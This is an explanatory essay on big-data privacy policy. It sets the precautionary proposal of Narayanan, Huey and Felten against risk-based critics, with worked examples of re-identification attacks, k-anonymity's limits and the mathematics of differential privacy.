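# Precautionary and risk-based approaches to big-data privacy: the proposal of Narayanan, Huey and Felten and its critics

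## How data without names is traced to people, and how the dispute began

De-identification means removing or altering details in a dataset so that its records are harder to connect to people. Hospitals, companies and governments do it so that others can use their records without learning whom they describe. Re-identification means connecting a de-identified record to the person it describes. Since about 2010, computer scientists, statisticians and lawyers have argued over how likely re-identification is and who should bear the burden of proof before data is released. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) put that burden on whoever releases the data. Their critics want the releaser to estimate the risk and weigh it against the data's potential benefits.

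### Why organisations share data, and what stays in it

Much of a dataset's value is to people who did not collect it. Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) gives the examples of health researchers exchanging patient records, websites selling transaction data to advertisers, and a bank passing customer data to its own marketing department. Other organisations publish data so that volunteers can analyse it. Sharing is routine in American health care. Sweeney, in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), counted 33 states that share or sell health records without names. *Risks to Patient Privacy* describes how researchers have used such state records to compare motorcycle accidents in states with and without helmet laws, and to study how race and place affect who takes part in clinical trials.

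Before sharing data, the holder removes personally identifying information (PII), meaning details such as names and social security numbers that many American rules list as identifying. The remaining data usually includes quasi-identifiers, which are details such as a birth date or postcode that identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. The holder can also delete these (suppression) or make them less precise (generalisation).

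Ohm works through an invented hospital table of twelve patients. If the hospital deletes name, birth date, sex and ZIP code (the American postcode), only race and complaint are left, and a researcher can count illnesses by race but do little else. So the hospital keeps the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code instead. Four of the patients, all of them white, then look like this:

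| Patient | Details the hospital holds | Details it releases | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 23 October 1964, male, 02138 | 1964, male, 021 | Short of breath |
| Philip | 13 August 1964, male, 02139 | 1964, male, 021 | Aching joints |
| Jamie | 5 May 1964, male, 02139 | 1964, male, 021 | Fever |
| Hilary | 15 March 1965, female, 02139 | 1965, female, 021 | Hypertension |

A colleague who knows Forest's birthday and address now finds three matching records and cannot tell which complaint is his. But Hilary is the only white woman in the table born in 1965, so anyone who knows she was a patient can still learn that she has hypertension. According to Ohm, these changes would nonetheless satisfy the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on health records.

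Hilary's row lacks a property called k-anonymity. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, requires every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others in the release. Forest's row meets this requirement when k is 3, but Hilary's fails even when k is 2. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the data holder can tell which details also appear in outside sources. If the holder guesses wrong, people are easier to find than the value of k suggests.

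Auxiliary information is anything an attacker knows or can obtain from outside the released dataset, and it can be quite ordinary. *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (Sweeney, 1997) gives the example of Provincetown, Massachusetts, where about five Black women lived all year round. A record with that ZIP code, race and sex could belong to very few people, and a local resident could name them all. Sweeney therefore distinguished "de-identified", which describes what the holder did to the data, from "anonymous", which would mean that nobody can link the result to a person.

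### The governor's hospital record

A linkage attack re-identifies people by matching details in a dataset with the same details in another source that has names. Latanya Sweeney carried out the best-known example in 1997, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, had given researchers the hospital data of about 135,000 employees and family members, and had sold a copy to industry. It had removed the names but left nearly a hundred attributes for each hospital visit. The data included the records of Governor William Weld, who, according to Ohm, assured the public that removing the names protected patients.

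1. Sweeney looked for details that the hospital file shared with some public source, and settled on birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.
2. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. It came on two diskettes and gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters.
3. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code.
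4. She looked up the same birth date, sex and ZIP code in the hospital file, which gave her the governor's diagnoses and prescriptions.
5. She checked the record against publicly known facts about Weld and, as Ohm tells it, sent it to the governor's office.

Like Weld, most Cambridge voters could be singled out by a few details. Sweeney's 1997 article reports that birth date alone singled out 12 percent of the people on the list, and birth date with sex 29 percent. Birth date with the five-digit ZIP code singled out 69 percent, and with the full nine-digit code 97 percent.

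These are shares of the voter list, though, which was far from complete. This was the main objection to the story from Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University. His paper *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) estimates that Cambridge had about 99,435 residents at the time, so 45 percent of them were not on the list. (Ohm's article gives the city 54,000 residents, which is roughly the number of voters.) An unregistered man in Weld's ZIP code might have had the same birthday, and the hospital record might have been that man's.

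Barth-Jones quantified the doubt about the match. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged fifty in the ZIP code. If there were as many at the time of the match, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62 percent. With 150 men, the lowest figure Barth-Jones thought plausible, it is about 66 percent.

That figure looks too low. The calculation includes all 174 men, but Sweeney's search had already shown that no other man on the voter list had Weld's birthday and ZIP code, so only a man missing from the list could have shared both. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35 percent of voting-age residents were missing from the list, which makes about 61 of the 174. The chance that none of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is about 85 percent. It was probably higher still, because this was a student district and men of fifty are more likely to register than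 students.

Barth-Jones's better argument concerns the news coverage. Weld collapsed in front of television cameras on 18 May 1996 while receiving an honorary degree. Newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day. Anyone who read them could have found his record without a voter list, and few patients get such publicity. A stranger would not normally know that a particular Cambridge resident was insured through the state, or had been in hospital at all.

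Two years later Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, took up the objection about the voter list. They added that people who were not on the list ran "zero risk". The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, replied that Sweeney needed only three facts about one man, not a complete list, and could have found them elsewhere if Weld had not been a voter. They pointed out that a minute on Wikipedia was enough to find the birth date and home ZIP code of Deval Patrick, the governor in 2014. A patient who is not registered to vote is still exposed to anyone who can learn the same three facts. If two people fit a record, its medical details may show which of them it describes, because an acquaintance can often see whether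 somebody has the condition.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the attacker starts with a record or a person. An attacker who starts with a nameless record has to rule out everyone else who might fit it, which is hard with an incomplete register. The job is much easier for an attacker who starts with a particular person and knows that this person is in the data. If only one record fits, it is that person's, however many unregistered neighbours share the birthday. Sweeney's match was sound because Weld was governor and the evening news had reported his hospital stay. It is much weaker evidence about what a stranger with a voter list could do to ordinary patients. Even for them, Barth-Jones estimated that such a list put about 29,000 Cambridge residents, 29 percent of the city, at some possible risk if they had also been in the hospital file.

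Neither side defends releasing full birth dates with five-digit ZIP codes. American officials cited Sweeney's Cambridge figures when they drafted the HIPAA privacy rule, which now allows only the year of birth and, usually, three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculated that under that standard, 7,299 other people would have matched Weld on age, sex and area. The calculation leaves out his influenza and stress test, which a reader of the 1996 newspapers could also have used to look for him.

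### A presumption in the law, and two approaches to replacing it

The Weld case mattered to lawyers because much privacy law rests on the presumption that data without PII may circulate freely. Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, found versions of this presumption in nearly every privacy statute, including HIPAA and the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The presumption suited lawmakers because, if anonymised data carried almost no risk, they never had to decide how much privacy to give up for medical research or commerce.

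Ohm's article challenged that confidence in anonymization. It drew on the Weld match and on newer attacks on data from AOL and Netflix, and concluded that data "can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". Ohm also thought the harm would accumulate, because each successful re-identification adds to the auxiliary information available for the next. Ohm argued that regulators should stop adding items to lists of PII and ask who will receive the data, what motives they have and how far they can be trusted. Sometimes regulators should reduce the flow of information, even if that somewhat limits innovation and free speech. Ohm acknowledged that some techniques are very hard to reverse, and aimed the criticism at "release-and-forget" anonymization, where the holder alters the data, hands it over and doesn't try to track what happens to it.

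When the risk of an action is uncertain, a precautionary approach puts the burden of justification on the person who wants to act. Under this approach, anyone who wants to release a dataset must give reasons to think the release is safe, without others first having to prove it dangerous.

Under a risk-based approach, the data holder estimates how likely re-identification is and how much harm it would do, then chooses safeguards to match. The holder may release the data once the remaining risk is acceptably small.

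Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, call the people on either side of the wider dispute formalists and pragmatists. The formalists, among them Narayanan and Felten, want mathematical rigour in any claim about privacy. The pragmatists, among them Barth-Jones, want workable ways to share useful data. Sweeney, they say, has a foot in both camps. The main texts appeared in this order:

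- 2010: Ohm's article came out in the *UCLA Law Review* and, in Narayanan and Felten's telling, started the debate over policy.
- 2011: Jane Yakowitz, a law professor who now publishes as Jane Bambauer, answered in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* that re-identification is unlikely in practice and that society loses knowledge when holders keep data back.
- May 2014: The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised President Obama, judged anonymisation "somewhat useful as an added safeguard" but not "a useful basis for policy".
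- June 2014: Cavoukian and Castro replied to such verdicts in ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight*, which defends properly done de-identification and warns that exaggerated fears could cut researchers off from data.
- 9 July 2014: Narayanan and Felten listed eight disagreements with Cavoukian and Castro in *No silver bullet*.
- 11 July 2014: Castro published a rejoinder.
- 24 July 2014: Khaled El Emam, a health-data researcher who had founded the de-identification company Privacy Analytics, and Luke Arbuckle took the pragmatists' side on the website of the Future of Privacy Forum, another Washington think tank.
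- March 2015: Narayanan and Felten, now with their Princeton colleague Joanna Huey, issued the precautionary paper, which became a book chapter in 2016.

Several of these writers had a stake in the answer. El Emam's company sold the service being criticised, and he had led the de-identification of one of the disputed datasets. Narayanan was a co-author of the Netflix attack. Expert opinion was also less settled than Narayanan and colleagues suggest. They present PCAST's verdict as the consensus of computer scientists who have studied the question, but Rubinstein and Hartzog count computer scientists among the pragmatists too. Ohm predicted in 2010 that most privacy experts would give up their faith in anonymisation within "maybe five, maybe more" years. Six years later, Rubinstein and Hartzog found the experts deeply divided and privacy law largely unchanged.

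## What Narayanan, Huey and Felten proposed

Narayanan, Huey and Felten use "ad hoc de-identification" for methods that carry no mathematical guarantee against unforeseen attacks, such as deleting names, shortening postcodes and making records k-anonymous. They contrast these methods with provable privacy, which rests on a proof rather than on guesses about what attackers know. The main example is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published results. They propose that an organisation should have to justify releasing a whole dataset to the public if ad hoc de-identification is all that protects the people in it.

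### Why they call the risk unknowable

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can take back data once it is published. In 2014 James Siddle noticed that Transport for London had put records of bicycle-hire trips online that included customer numbers. According to Quartz's *London's bike-share program unwittingly revealed its cyclists' movements*, the agency blamed an administrative error and said it had removed the data as soon as it learned of the problem. But Siddle had already downloaded the file, and anyone else could have done the same.

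Attackers also get better after a release, because researchers publish new methods and more auxiliary information becomes available. In 2014 the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, published what it had paid named physicians for their services. Narayanan and colleagues point out that such a list could help someone match doctors, and then patients, to insurance claims that another organisation had released earlier. The payments covered a later year than those claims, but whoever de-identified the claims could not have counted on that. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) describes a more recent case from Japan, in which researchers recovered the real dates in a published dataset of 100,000 people's movements. Two known places and times were then enough to single out about 97 percent of the people.

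Supporters of the risk-based approach accept this. In its *City of Seattle Open Data Risk Assessment* (2018), the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) acknowledged that a city can probably never retract data it has published, and called de-identification "a moving target". But data that becomes easier to re-identify does not always become more harmful. Where someone cycled in 2012 matters less once they have moved house and changed jobs, whereas their genome stays the same for life.

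Narayanan and colleagues argue that the few known attacks are a poor guide to the real number. Journals want new techniques, so later uses of an old one rarely appear in print, and criminals do not announce their successes. Narayanan and Felten add that reviewers regularly reject re-identification papers for being too simple. These are good reasons not to treat the small number of published attacks as proof of safety. They are less convincing against El Emam and Arbuckle's point in *De-Identification* (2014) that only two of the 14 attacks they knew of involved data de-identified to an existing standard, and that those two had little success. A researcher who broke such a dataset on a large scale would have something new to report and good reason to publish it.

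Narayanan and Felten also argue against relying on data holders to learn from each attack and do better next time. Computer-security experts call this approach "penetrate and patch", because it repairs each hole only after somebody has broken in, and they criticise it because attackers keep finding new holes. Narayanan and Felten argue that it works even worse for data. People install software patches to protect their own machines, but somebody with a copy of a leaky dataset has no reason to swap it for a less useful version, and nobody can force the exchange. Their example is a file of about 173 million New York taxi trips, in which the city had disguised the cab and driver numbers with a code that an outsider soon reversed. A better code would have helped the drivers but not a passenger whom a stalker had seen getting into a cab, because the stalker could still look up where the trip ended.

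El Emam and Arbuckle reject comparisons between re-identification and hacking. They argue that a break-in that works on one copy of a system works on every copy, while someone who re-identifies one record may fail with all the others. They are right that a single success does not show how many people are exposed. But even if only a few are, tightening de-identification afterward doesn't help them, because it protects only people whose records are released later. The HIPAA privacy rule, for example, came too late for patients whose full birth dates and ZIP codes were already in circulation.

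Narayanan, Huey and Felten call the risk "unknowable" because any estimate depends on what it assumes attackers know. For the Heritage Health Prize data, a set of insurance claims released for a contest, El Emam's team put the probability of re-identification below 1 percent, while Narayanan found up to 12.5 percent of members at risk. Nobody can list the datasets that will be released over the next twenty years, so nobody can tell which assumptions will hold.

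Most of the argument depends on this step. If a custodian could set a reliable ceiling on the future risk, its calculation could account for permanence and improving attacks. The claim that it cannot is more convincing for high-dimensional data, which has so many details about each person that nearly every record is unique. In the Netflix data, for example, the average customer had 213 film ratings, each with a date. For simple census tables, Narayanan, Huey and Felten accept that statisticians' usual methods seem to avoid privacy violations fairly well. Their abstract calls the probability of a future privacy violation "essentially unknowable" for ad hoc methods in general, but they later call the estimates for high-dimensional data weak lower bounds. The claim is therefore best read as one about high-dimensional data.

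Even there, "lower bound" is too strong. A figure such as 12.5 percent is the share of people whom an attacker who knows certain facts could find. It leaves out the chance that such an attacker exists and tries, and El Emam and Arbuckle object that hardly anyone would know as much as Narayanan's attacker does. The real risk could therefore be lower than an estimate as well as higher. But the argument requires only that the custodian have no upper bound on the risk, and that remains true.

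Narayanan, Huey and Felten put the burden on the releaser because the releaser controls how far the data travels. An unknown risk alone would not justify this choice, since withholding data also has uncertain drawbacks, and they cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that strong precaution would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Timing also supports their choice, because a privacy advocate usually cannot test a dataset until it is public, when it is too late for a bad result to prevent the release. A holder who withholds data can still publish it later, whereas publication cannot be reversed.

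### How weak the precaution is

Narayanan and colleagues call their version of the precautionary principle weak. The mildest versions permit regulation when a risk is uncertain, while the strictest forbid an activity until someone proves that its risk is acceptable.

Narayanan, Huey and Felten would end the presumption in favour of data without PII, but only for releases to the general public. The releaser would have to give reasons and, at a minimum, limit the data to the smallest audience that could deliver the intended benefit. They do not ask anyone to prove that the risk is zero, and they do not declare all data identifiable in law. They also do not make the burden of proof a single legal requirement, because datasets differ too much. They do not want data holders to give up ad hoc methods. Narayanan called de-identification "often useful as an additional privacy measure" in *What should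 we do about re-identification?*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

Narayanan, Huey and Felten expect that unlimited release to the entire public will "almost never" be the best choice, but they leave open how good a releaser's justification has to be. If the risk can't be known, a releaser who relied on ad hoc methods could never show that the benefits exceed it, and so could never meet a strict burden of proof. In practice, the burden has to be a duty to consider narrower options and explain why they are inadequate.

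In a footnote they give an alternative test that avoids the problem. The releaser could show that publication would be worthwhile even with everyone's name attached to their record. Let B be the benefit of the release, H the harm if somebody re-identified every person in the data, and p the fraction of that harm that will actually occur. An ordinary weighing of costs and benefits favours release when

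B > p × H.

Narayanan and colleagues say that no one knows p for ad hoc methods. But p cannot be more than 1, so if B is greater than H, the release is worthwhile whatever the value of p.

Suppose that H is 100 and B is 5. If p is 1 percent, the expected harm is 1, which is less than B, and the data should be released. If p is 12.5 percent, the expected harm is 12.5, and the data should not be released. The decision would therefore depend on how a dispute over p, like the one about the Heritage Health Prize data, was settled. Under the names-attached test, the release fails whatever the value of p, because 5 is less than 100. Narayanan, Huey and Felten expect this test to be much more restrictive in most cases than a duty to narrow the release. A file of home broadband speeds might pass it, but hardly any file of medical records would.

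Some practitioners wondered whether they could carry the burden. Responsible Data's *Who's responsible for checking how data is de-identified?* (2015) put the question to advocacy organisations, whose staff often have little experience with large datasets. FPF faced the same difficulty in Seattle, and designed its method for officials who work "without access to a bevy of expert statisticians, privacy lawyers, or philosophers". A small charity needs no statistics to share a file with three named researchers instead of publishing it online, but running a query service or applying differential privacy takes money and skill.

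### What governments could do

Narayanan and colleagues rely more on incentives than on legislation, which they consider slower and less flexible. Governments fund much of the work done by privacy researchers and by scientists who use data. As funders, they could encourage privacy researchers to work with the people who would use their methods, and could favour data projects that adopt provable privacy.

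Governments could also buy systems with provable privacy built in, or offer their own data through a differentially private query service, which would give analysts a reason to learn to use it. Two systems with provable privacy were already in use in 2015: OnTheMap, a Census Bureau map of where Americans live and work, and RAPPOR, Google's tool for collecting statistics from its users.

Narayanan, Huey and Felten also want better notices. A data collector would briefly tell people how it will protect their records and whether someone might re-identify them anyway. A link would give more detail, including why the collector is confident that re-identification will not occur. This last request is odd, because if the rest of their argument is right, a collector who relies on ad hoc methods has no basis for such confidence.

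People could also choose stronger or weaker protection for their own records. Patients with rare diseases, for instance, might want researchers to have their data whatever the risk. Narayanan, Huey and Felten concede that many people would ignore or misunderstand a notice. El Emam and Arbuckle warn that when sharing depends on consent, certain groups refuse it, and the remaining records no longer represent everyone.

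### The six cases

For six common situations the authors give separate advice, numbered from 0.

- Case 0 concerns companies that track people and defend it by saying that they collect no PII. Regulators should not accept this as an adequate safeguard. They could require consent for tracking and fund tools that block it. They should also watch how companies use the data, because discrimination does as much harm when the company doesn't know anyone's name.
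- Case 1 concerns companies that sell data to one another. Lawmakers should stop exempting "anonymised" records from privacy rules unless strong provable privacy protects them. Meanwhile, contracts should forbid resale and limit how buyers use the data and how long they keep it, and sellers should disclose the practice in their privacy policies.
- Case 2 concerns scientists who want to study data held by companies. Companies do less publishable research than the public would want, since most of the benefit goes to others. Governments should therefore sponsor academics to work inside them. Other visiting researchers could check the results by repeating experiments on new users.
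- Case 3 concerns data-mining contests such as the Netflix Prize. Organisers should consider inviting fewer contestants, especially when they expect known methods to work, and should use provable privacy whenever possible. Otherwise they should proceed in stages. Contestants could start with a sample or with artificial data, and the best of them could then get fuller data under contract or send their programs to run on the organiser's computers.
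- Case 4 concerns scientific research in general. Most of the benefit of sharing comes from other scientists having the data, so a restricted system is enough. The authors' model is the State Inpatient Databases, a collection of American hospital records. Users take an online course, pay a fee, describe their project and sign an agreement not to identify anyone.
- Case 5 concerns open government data. Citizens usually cannot opt out, nobody can foresee all the useful purposes, and restricted access defeats the aim of transparency. But most of these datasets do not follow individuals over time, and de-identification is "a valuable approach" to keep them from doing so by accident. For high-dimensional data, governments should use provable privacy or wait until they can.

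The advice on data sales comes closest to a general legal rule. Without the exemption, privacy laws would treat a company that sold customer records without names much like one that sold them with names, unless it used provable privacy methods. Narayanan, Huey and Felten would therefore have the law presume that data is identifiable in a large part of the data trade, though they do not claim that all data is.

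Narayanan, Huey and Felten are more lenient about open government data, but less clear. Steve Song, commenting on Responsible Data's article, thought they "waffle a bit" here. He could not decide whether governments should publish by default or analyse the risks first, and suggested green, amber and red labels for datasets that need different amounts of caution. Narayanan, Huey and Felten base their answer on whether the data is high-dimensional but give no threshold, so officials would have to guess how to treat a dataset of moderate dimension.

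### A city's bicycle records

Suppose a city runs a bicycle-hire scheme with 60,000 members. For each trip it records a permanent rider number, the two stations, the start and end times to the second, and the rider's sex and year of birth. It has deleted names and payment details. The city wants to publish a year of trips, mainly to help planners inside and outside the city government decide where to put new stations and cycle lanes. Narayanan and colleagues offer eight questions for a data holder in this position, which the city might answer as follows.

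| Question | Answer for the bicycle records |
|---|---|
| Can the city use a provable privacy method? | Yes, for counts of trips between stations, with small random errors added. Counts for quiet routes would be unreliable. |
| Can it keep the data on its own system and let researchers query it? | Yes, if it can pay for the staff and servers. |
| Would statistics achieve most of the benefit, without individual records? | Yes for choosing sites, but not for studying how people's habits change. |
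| Would a limited release be similarly useful? | Yes for planners and universities. Journalists and app developers would lose out. |
| Can it release several versions? | Yes: counts for everyone, single trips for registered researchers, and trips linked by rider for the few projects that need them. |
| Can it make recipients sign contracts on use and transfer? | Yes. These would forbid them to identify riders or pass the data on. |
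| Can it require ethics training? | Yes, for anyone who receives linked trips. |
| Can it ask recipients who they are and why they want the data? | Yes, for everything except the counts. |

The city would publish the counts and share individual trips only under contract.

A custodian who follows the risk-based approach would agree with much of this. FPF's method for Seattle can also lead to limited access or no release, and El Emam and Arbuckle treat contracts as part of the risk assessment. Neither side would publish the rider numbers. Siddle used London's customer numbers to map six months of one commuter's trips. The map pointed to a home in Limehouse, a job at King's Cross and a second address where the rider sometimes seemed to spend the night. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) searched for themselves in published records of Melbourne's public-transport cards, as they describe in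 *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*. The time of one journey matched 59 cards, and adding a second journey left only one.

The two approaches differ on how to handle a file of individual trips that omits rider numbers, sex and year of birth. In 2016, Seattle's mayor ordered that the city's data should be "open by preference" after screening for privacy and security. Under such a policy, an official needs a reason to withhold the file. A risk-based custodian might round the times, remove trips on rarely used routes and estimate how many riders an outsider could still identify, then publish the file if the estimate fell below a chosen threshold. Citi Bike's *System data* describes the files of individual trips that New York's scheme already publishes. They give the stations, the start and end times and whether the rider is a member, but no longer the rider's sex and year of birth.

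Deleting rider numbers protects people only if nobody can work out which trips were made by the same person. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tried to group trips by rider in GPS records from Berlin and Beijing.

1. Their program joined two trips if one began where the other had just ended and no other trip fitted.
2. It guessed where people lived from places where trips began in the morning or ended in the evening, and grouped the trips around each home.
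3. It merged groups that had rarely visited places in common.

Ströbl and Kapp then imagined an attacker who knew four random points from a person's trips. For the most exposed quarter of the people in the Berlin data, this attacker would recover 86 percent of a person's trips on average, and 4 percent of the trips attributed to that person would be somebody else's. In Beijing the figures were 66 and 23 percent. Cutting 100 to 300 metres off both ends of every trip made the attack less successful in Berlin but not in Beijing.

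These results give the city reason for concern, but they do not measure the risk to its riders. Each dataset covered fewer than 75 people, and a GPS trace is much more precise than a pair of docking stations. To identify homes, the program excluded any place where several trips began close together in the morning, which would rule out the busy stations of a scheme with 60,000 members.

Ströbl and Kapp suggest that data holders run their attack as a test before they release data. A risk-based custodian could run this test and publish the file if the attack failed. Narayanan and colleagues would see this as another case of "penetrate and patch", because a file that withstands today's attacks may not withstand the next one, and by then the city could not withdraw it. In this example the city loses little by taking the precautionary approach, because counts are enough to choose sites for stations.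 The choice would be harder if residents needed records of individual trips to check whether the operator was neglecting their neighbourhood.

### Castro's charge

Eight months before the precautionary paper appeared, Castro accused Narayanan and Felten of holding a much more extreme view than the paper's. They had written in 2014 that "there is no evidence that de-identification works either in theory or in practice". In ITIF's *Meet the New “De-Identification Deniers”*, Castro read this as a claim that anonymous data does not exist, and warned that it "suggests data custodians should never release de-identified data sets".

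Castro offered the Pew Research Center's survey data as a counterexample, since Pew publishes it regularly and Castro knew of nobody who had re-identified it. Castro also cited ballots, which election officials strip of anything that identifies the voter before they count them. Castro argued that New York had simply used a bad method on the taxi file, and compared drawing a broader conclusion to calling every high-school student an expert lock pick for opening unlocked doors.

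These examples are good counterexamples to the sweeping claim that de-identification "doesn't work". A ballot contains very little that an outsider could match with other data. Narayanan and Felten had explained in a footnote that "doesn't work" meant that de-identification does not resist deliberate attempts at re-identification, but an ordinary secret ballot does resist them. They and Huey gave up the sweeping version of the claim in 2015, when they accepted that simple census tables seem fairly safe.

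Castro was wrong about the policy. The 2014 article ends with three options for custodians, including differential privacy and legal agreements, which are both ways to share data. In 2015 Narayanan, Huey and Felten explained how to give data to contestants, scientists and other companies, and recommended de-identification for some public releases. With few exceptions, they oppose putting detailed records about individuals where anyone can download them.

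Castro also conceded that location data and other high-dimensional data are hard to de-identify and, like Narayanan and colleagues, wanted more federal money for privacy research. Their remaining disagreement was over how to handle such data in the meantime. Castro wanted the field to develop best practices for de-identifying it, whereas Narayanan and colleagues wanted custodians to use provable privacy methods where they can and otherwise share the data with fewer people.

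## What can be proved about the privacy of released data

Differential privacy avoids the main weaknesses of k-anonymity. But the strength of its guarantee depends on a parameter, epsilon, that someone has to choose, and many organisations have chosen large values, which weaken the guarantee.

### Where k-anonymity fails

An attacker who knows nothing but a person's quasi-identifiers cannot narrow that person down to fewer than k records in a k-anonymous table. This invented hospital table is 3-anonymous if the quasi-identifiers are decade of birth and postcode area:

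| Record | Born | Postcode area | Month of visit | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1960s | 021 | March | Liver cancer |
| 2 | 1960s | 021 | June | Liver cancer |
| 3 | 1960s | 021 | June | Liver cancer |
| 4 | 1970s | 021 | March | Asthma |
| 5 | 1970s | 021 | April | Diabetes |
| 6 | 1970s | 021 | September | Broken wrist |

Suppose an attacker knows that Alice, born in 1964, is in the table. Any of the first three records could be hers, but all three show liver cancer, so the attacker learns her diagnosis. Narayanan and colleagues point out that even if only nine of the ten records in a group showed the disease, the attacker could be fairly sure of her diagnosis.

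Researchers responded with stricter rules. One, l-diversity, requires several different diagnoses in each group. Another, t-closeness, requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Records 4 to 6 have three different diagnoses, so they would satisfy l-diversity even if it required three per group. But if Ben, who was born in 1975, tells a colleague that he was in hospital in April, the colleague can work out from the table that he has diabetes. The hospital could treat the month as a quasi-identifier too and publish only the year, but then nobody could use the table to study seasonal illness.

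This problem gets rapidly worse as the number of attributes grows. If a dataset contains 20 yes-or-no facts about each of a million patients, any of which an attacker might know, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or slightly more than one per patient. If the facts were independent and evenly split, about 38 percent of patients would have a unique combination. With 30 facts, about 99.9 percent would. Real facts are correlated, so more of them would be needed to single out as many people, but Netflix customers rate hundreds of films.

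In 2005 Charu Aggarwal, a computer scientist at IBM, analysed what it would take to make such data k-anonymous. When records have many attributes, even the two most similar people differ in nearly as many ways as two people picked at random. To make their records identical, the holder has to blur almost everything. Aggarwal concluded that the holder must either suppress most of the data or give up the desired level of anonymity, even when k is 2.

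The guarantee also covers only one table at a time. Suppose Dora visited two hospitals that each publish a 3-anonymous table. The conditions listed for her group are asthma, diabetes and a broken wrist in one table, and diabetes, migraine and anaemia in the other. If both hospitals treated her for the same illness, it must be diabetes. A larger k would make such coincidences rarer but would not rule them out. The computer scientist Aloni Cohen has since built working attacks on k-anonymous data.

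### Why no useful release can prevent every disclosure

Publishing only totals does not avoid these problems if the holder answers too many questions too accurately, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. Suppose 1,000 people each have a secret "yes" or "no", and the holder will say how many people in any chosen group have a "yes", with an error of at most 2.

1. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 1,000 secrets that fits all the answers. At least one list must fit, because the true one does.
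2. Consider the people whom this list wrongly marks "yes". The list puts the number of "yes" secrets among them at the size of the group, while the true number is zero. Both are within 2 of the published answer, so the group has at most four members.
3. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most four people "no". It is therefore right about at least 992 of the 1,000.

Nobody could ask about every possible group that can be drawn from 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also gave a faster attack. It needs only about n(log n)² answers for n people, provided the errors are well below the square root of n. For 1,000 people this means tens of thousands of answers, and a statistical agency may publish far more than that.

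Larger errors prevent reconstruction, but they cannot achieve the ideal that statisticians once set themselves. Tore Dalenius proposed a strict definition of disclosure in 1977. As *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) restates it, a disclosure has occurred if somebody can determine a person's record more accurately with the published statistics than without them.

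Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft Research, proved in 2006 that no useful release can prevent all disclosures of this kind when there is no limit on the auxiliary information an attacker may have. In her best-known example, Alan Turing's height is secret, but an attacker knows that he was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker learns Turing's height.

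The general proof works in much the same way. A useful release contains information that people could not have predicted, so it can serve as the key to a code. An attacker who already holds a coded message containing somebody's secret can use the release to decode it.

Turing was not a Lithuanian woman, so the survey held no record of him, and leaving him out could not have protected him. Dwork concluded that a data holder should aim to limit only what people learn because a particular person's record is in the data. Differential privacy sets such a limit but does not prevent inferences like the one about Turing, and *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* defends that choice.

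### The definition, and how noise satisfies it

A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here M is the whole procedure, including a random step, that turns the data into something published. D might be a clinic's file with Anna's record in it, and D′ the same file without her. S is any group of outputs, such as those where the published count is above 30. Pr is the probability that the output falls in S, taken over the randomness in M. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is zero or more. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so Anna's record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any output by more than a factor of e^ε.

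If ε were zero, the output would have the same probabilities whatever the data, so it would be useless. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Many organisations use a looser version that adds a tiny number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the inequality. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, describe δ as the probability that the ε limit fails, and note a rule of thumb that keeps it below 1/n² for a dataset of n records.

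The original way to meet the definition is to add random noise to a true answer. It comes from a 2006 conference paper, whose journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. For a count of diabetic patients, it works like this:

1. The clinic works out how much one person can change the answer. Anna can change a count by at most 1.
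2. It draws a random number x from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Small numbers are the most likely, and large ones quickly become rare.
3. It adds x to the true count and publishes the sum.

Suppose the true count is 31 with Anna and 30 without her. The chance of publishing a number y is proportional to e^(−ε|y−31|) if she is included and e^(−ε|y−30|) if she is not. The distances from y to 31 and to 30 differ by at most 1, so the two chances differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

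With ε at 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count about 95 percent of the time. With ε at 0.1, that margin grows to 30, which is almost as large as a count of 31 but negligible for a count of 31,000. Differential privacy therefore suits large populations better than small groups.

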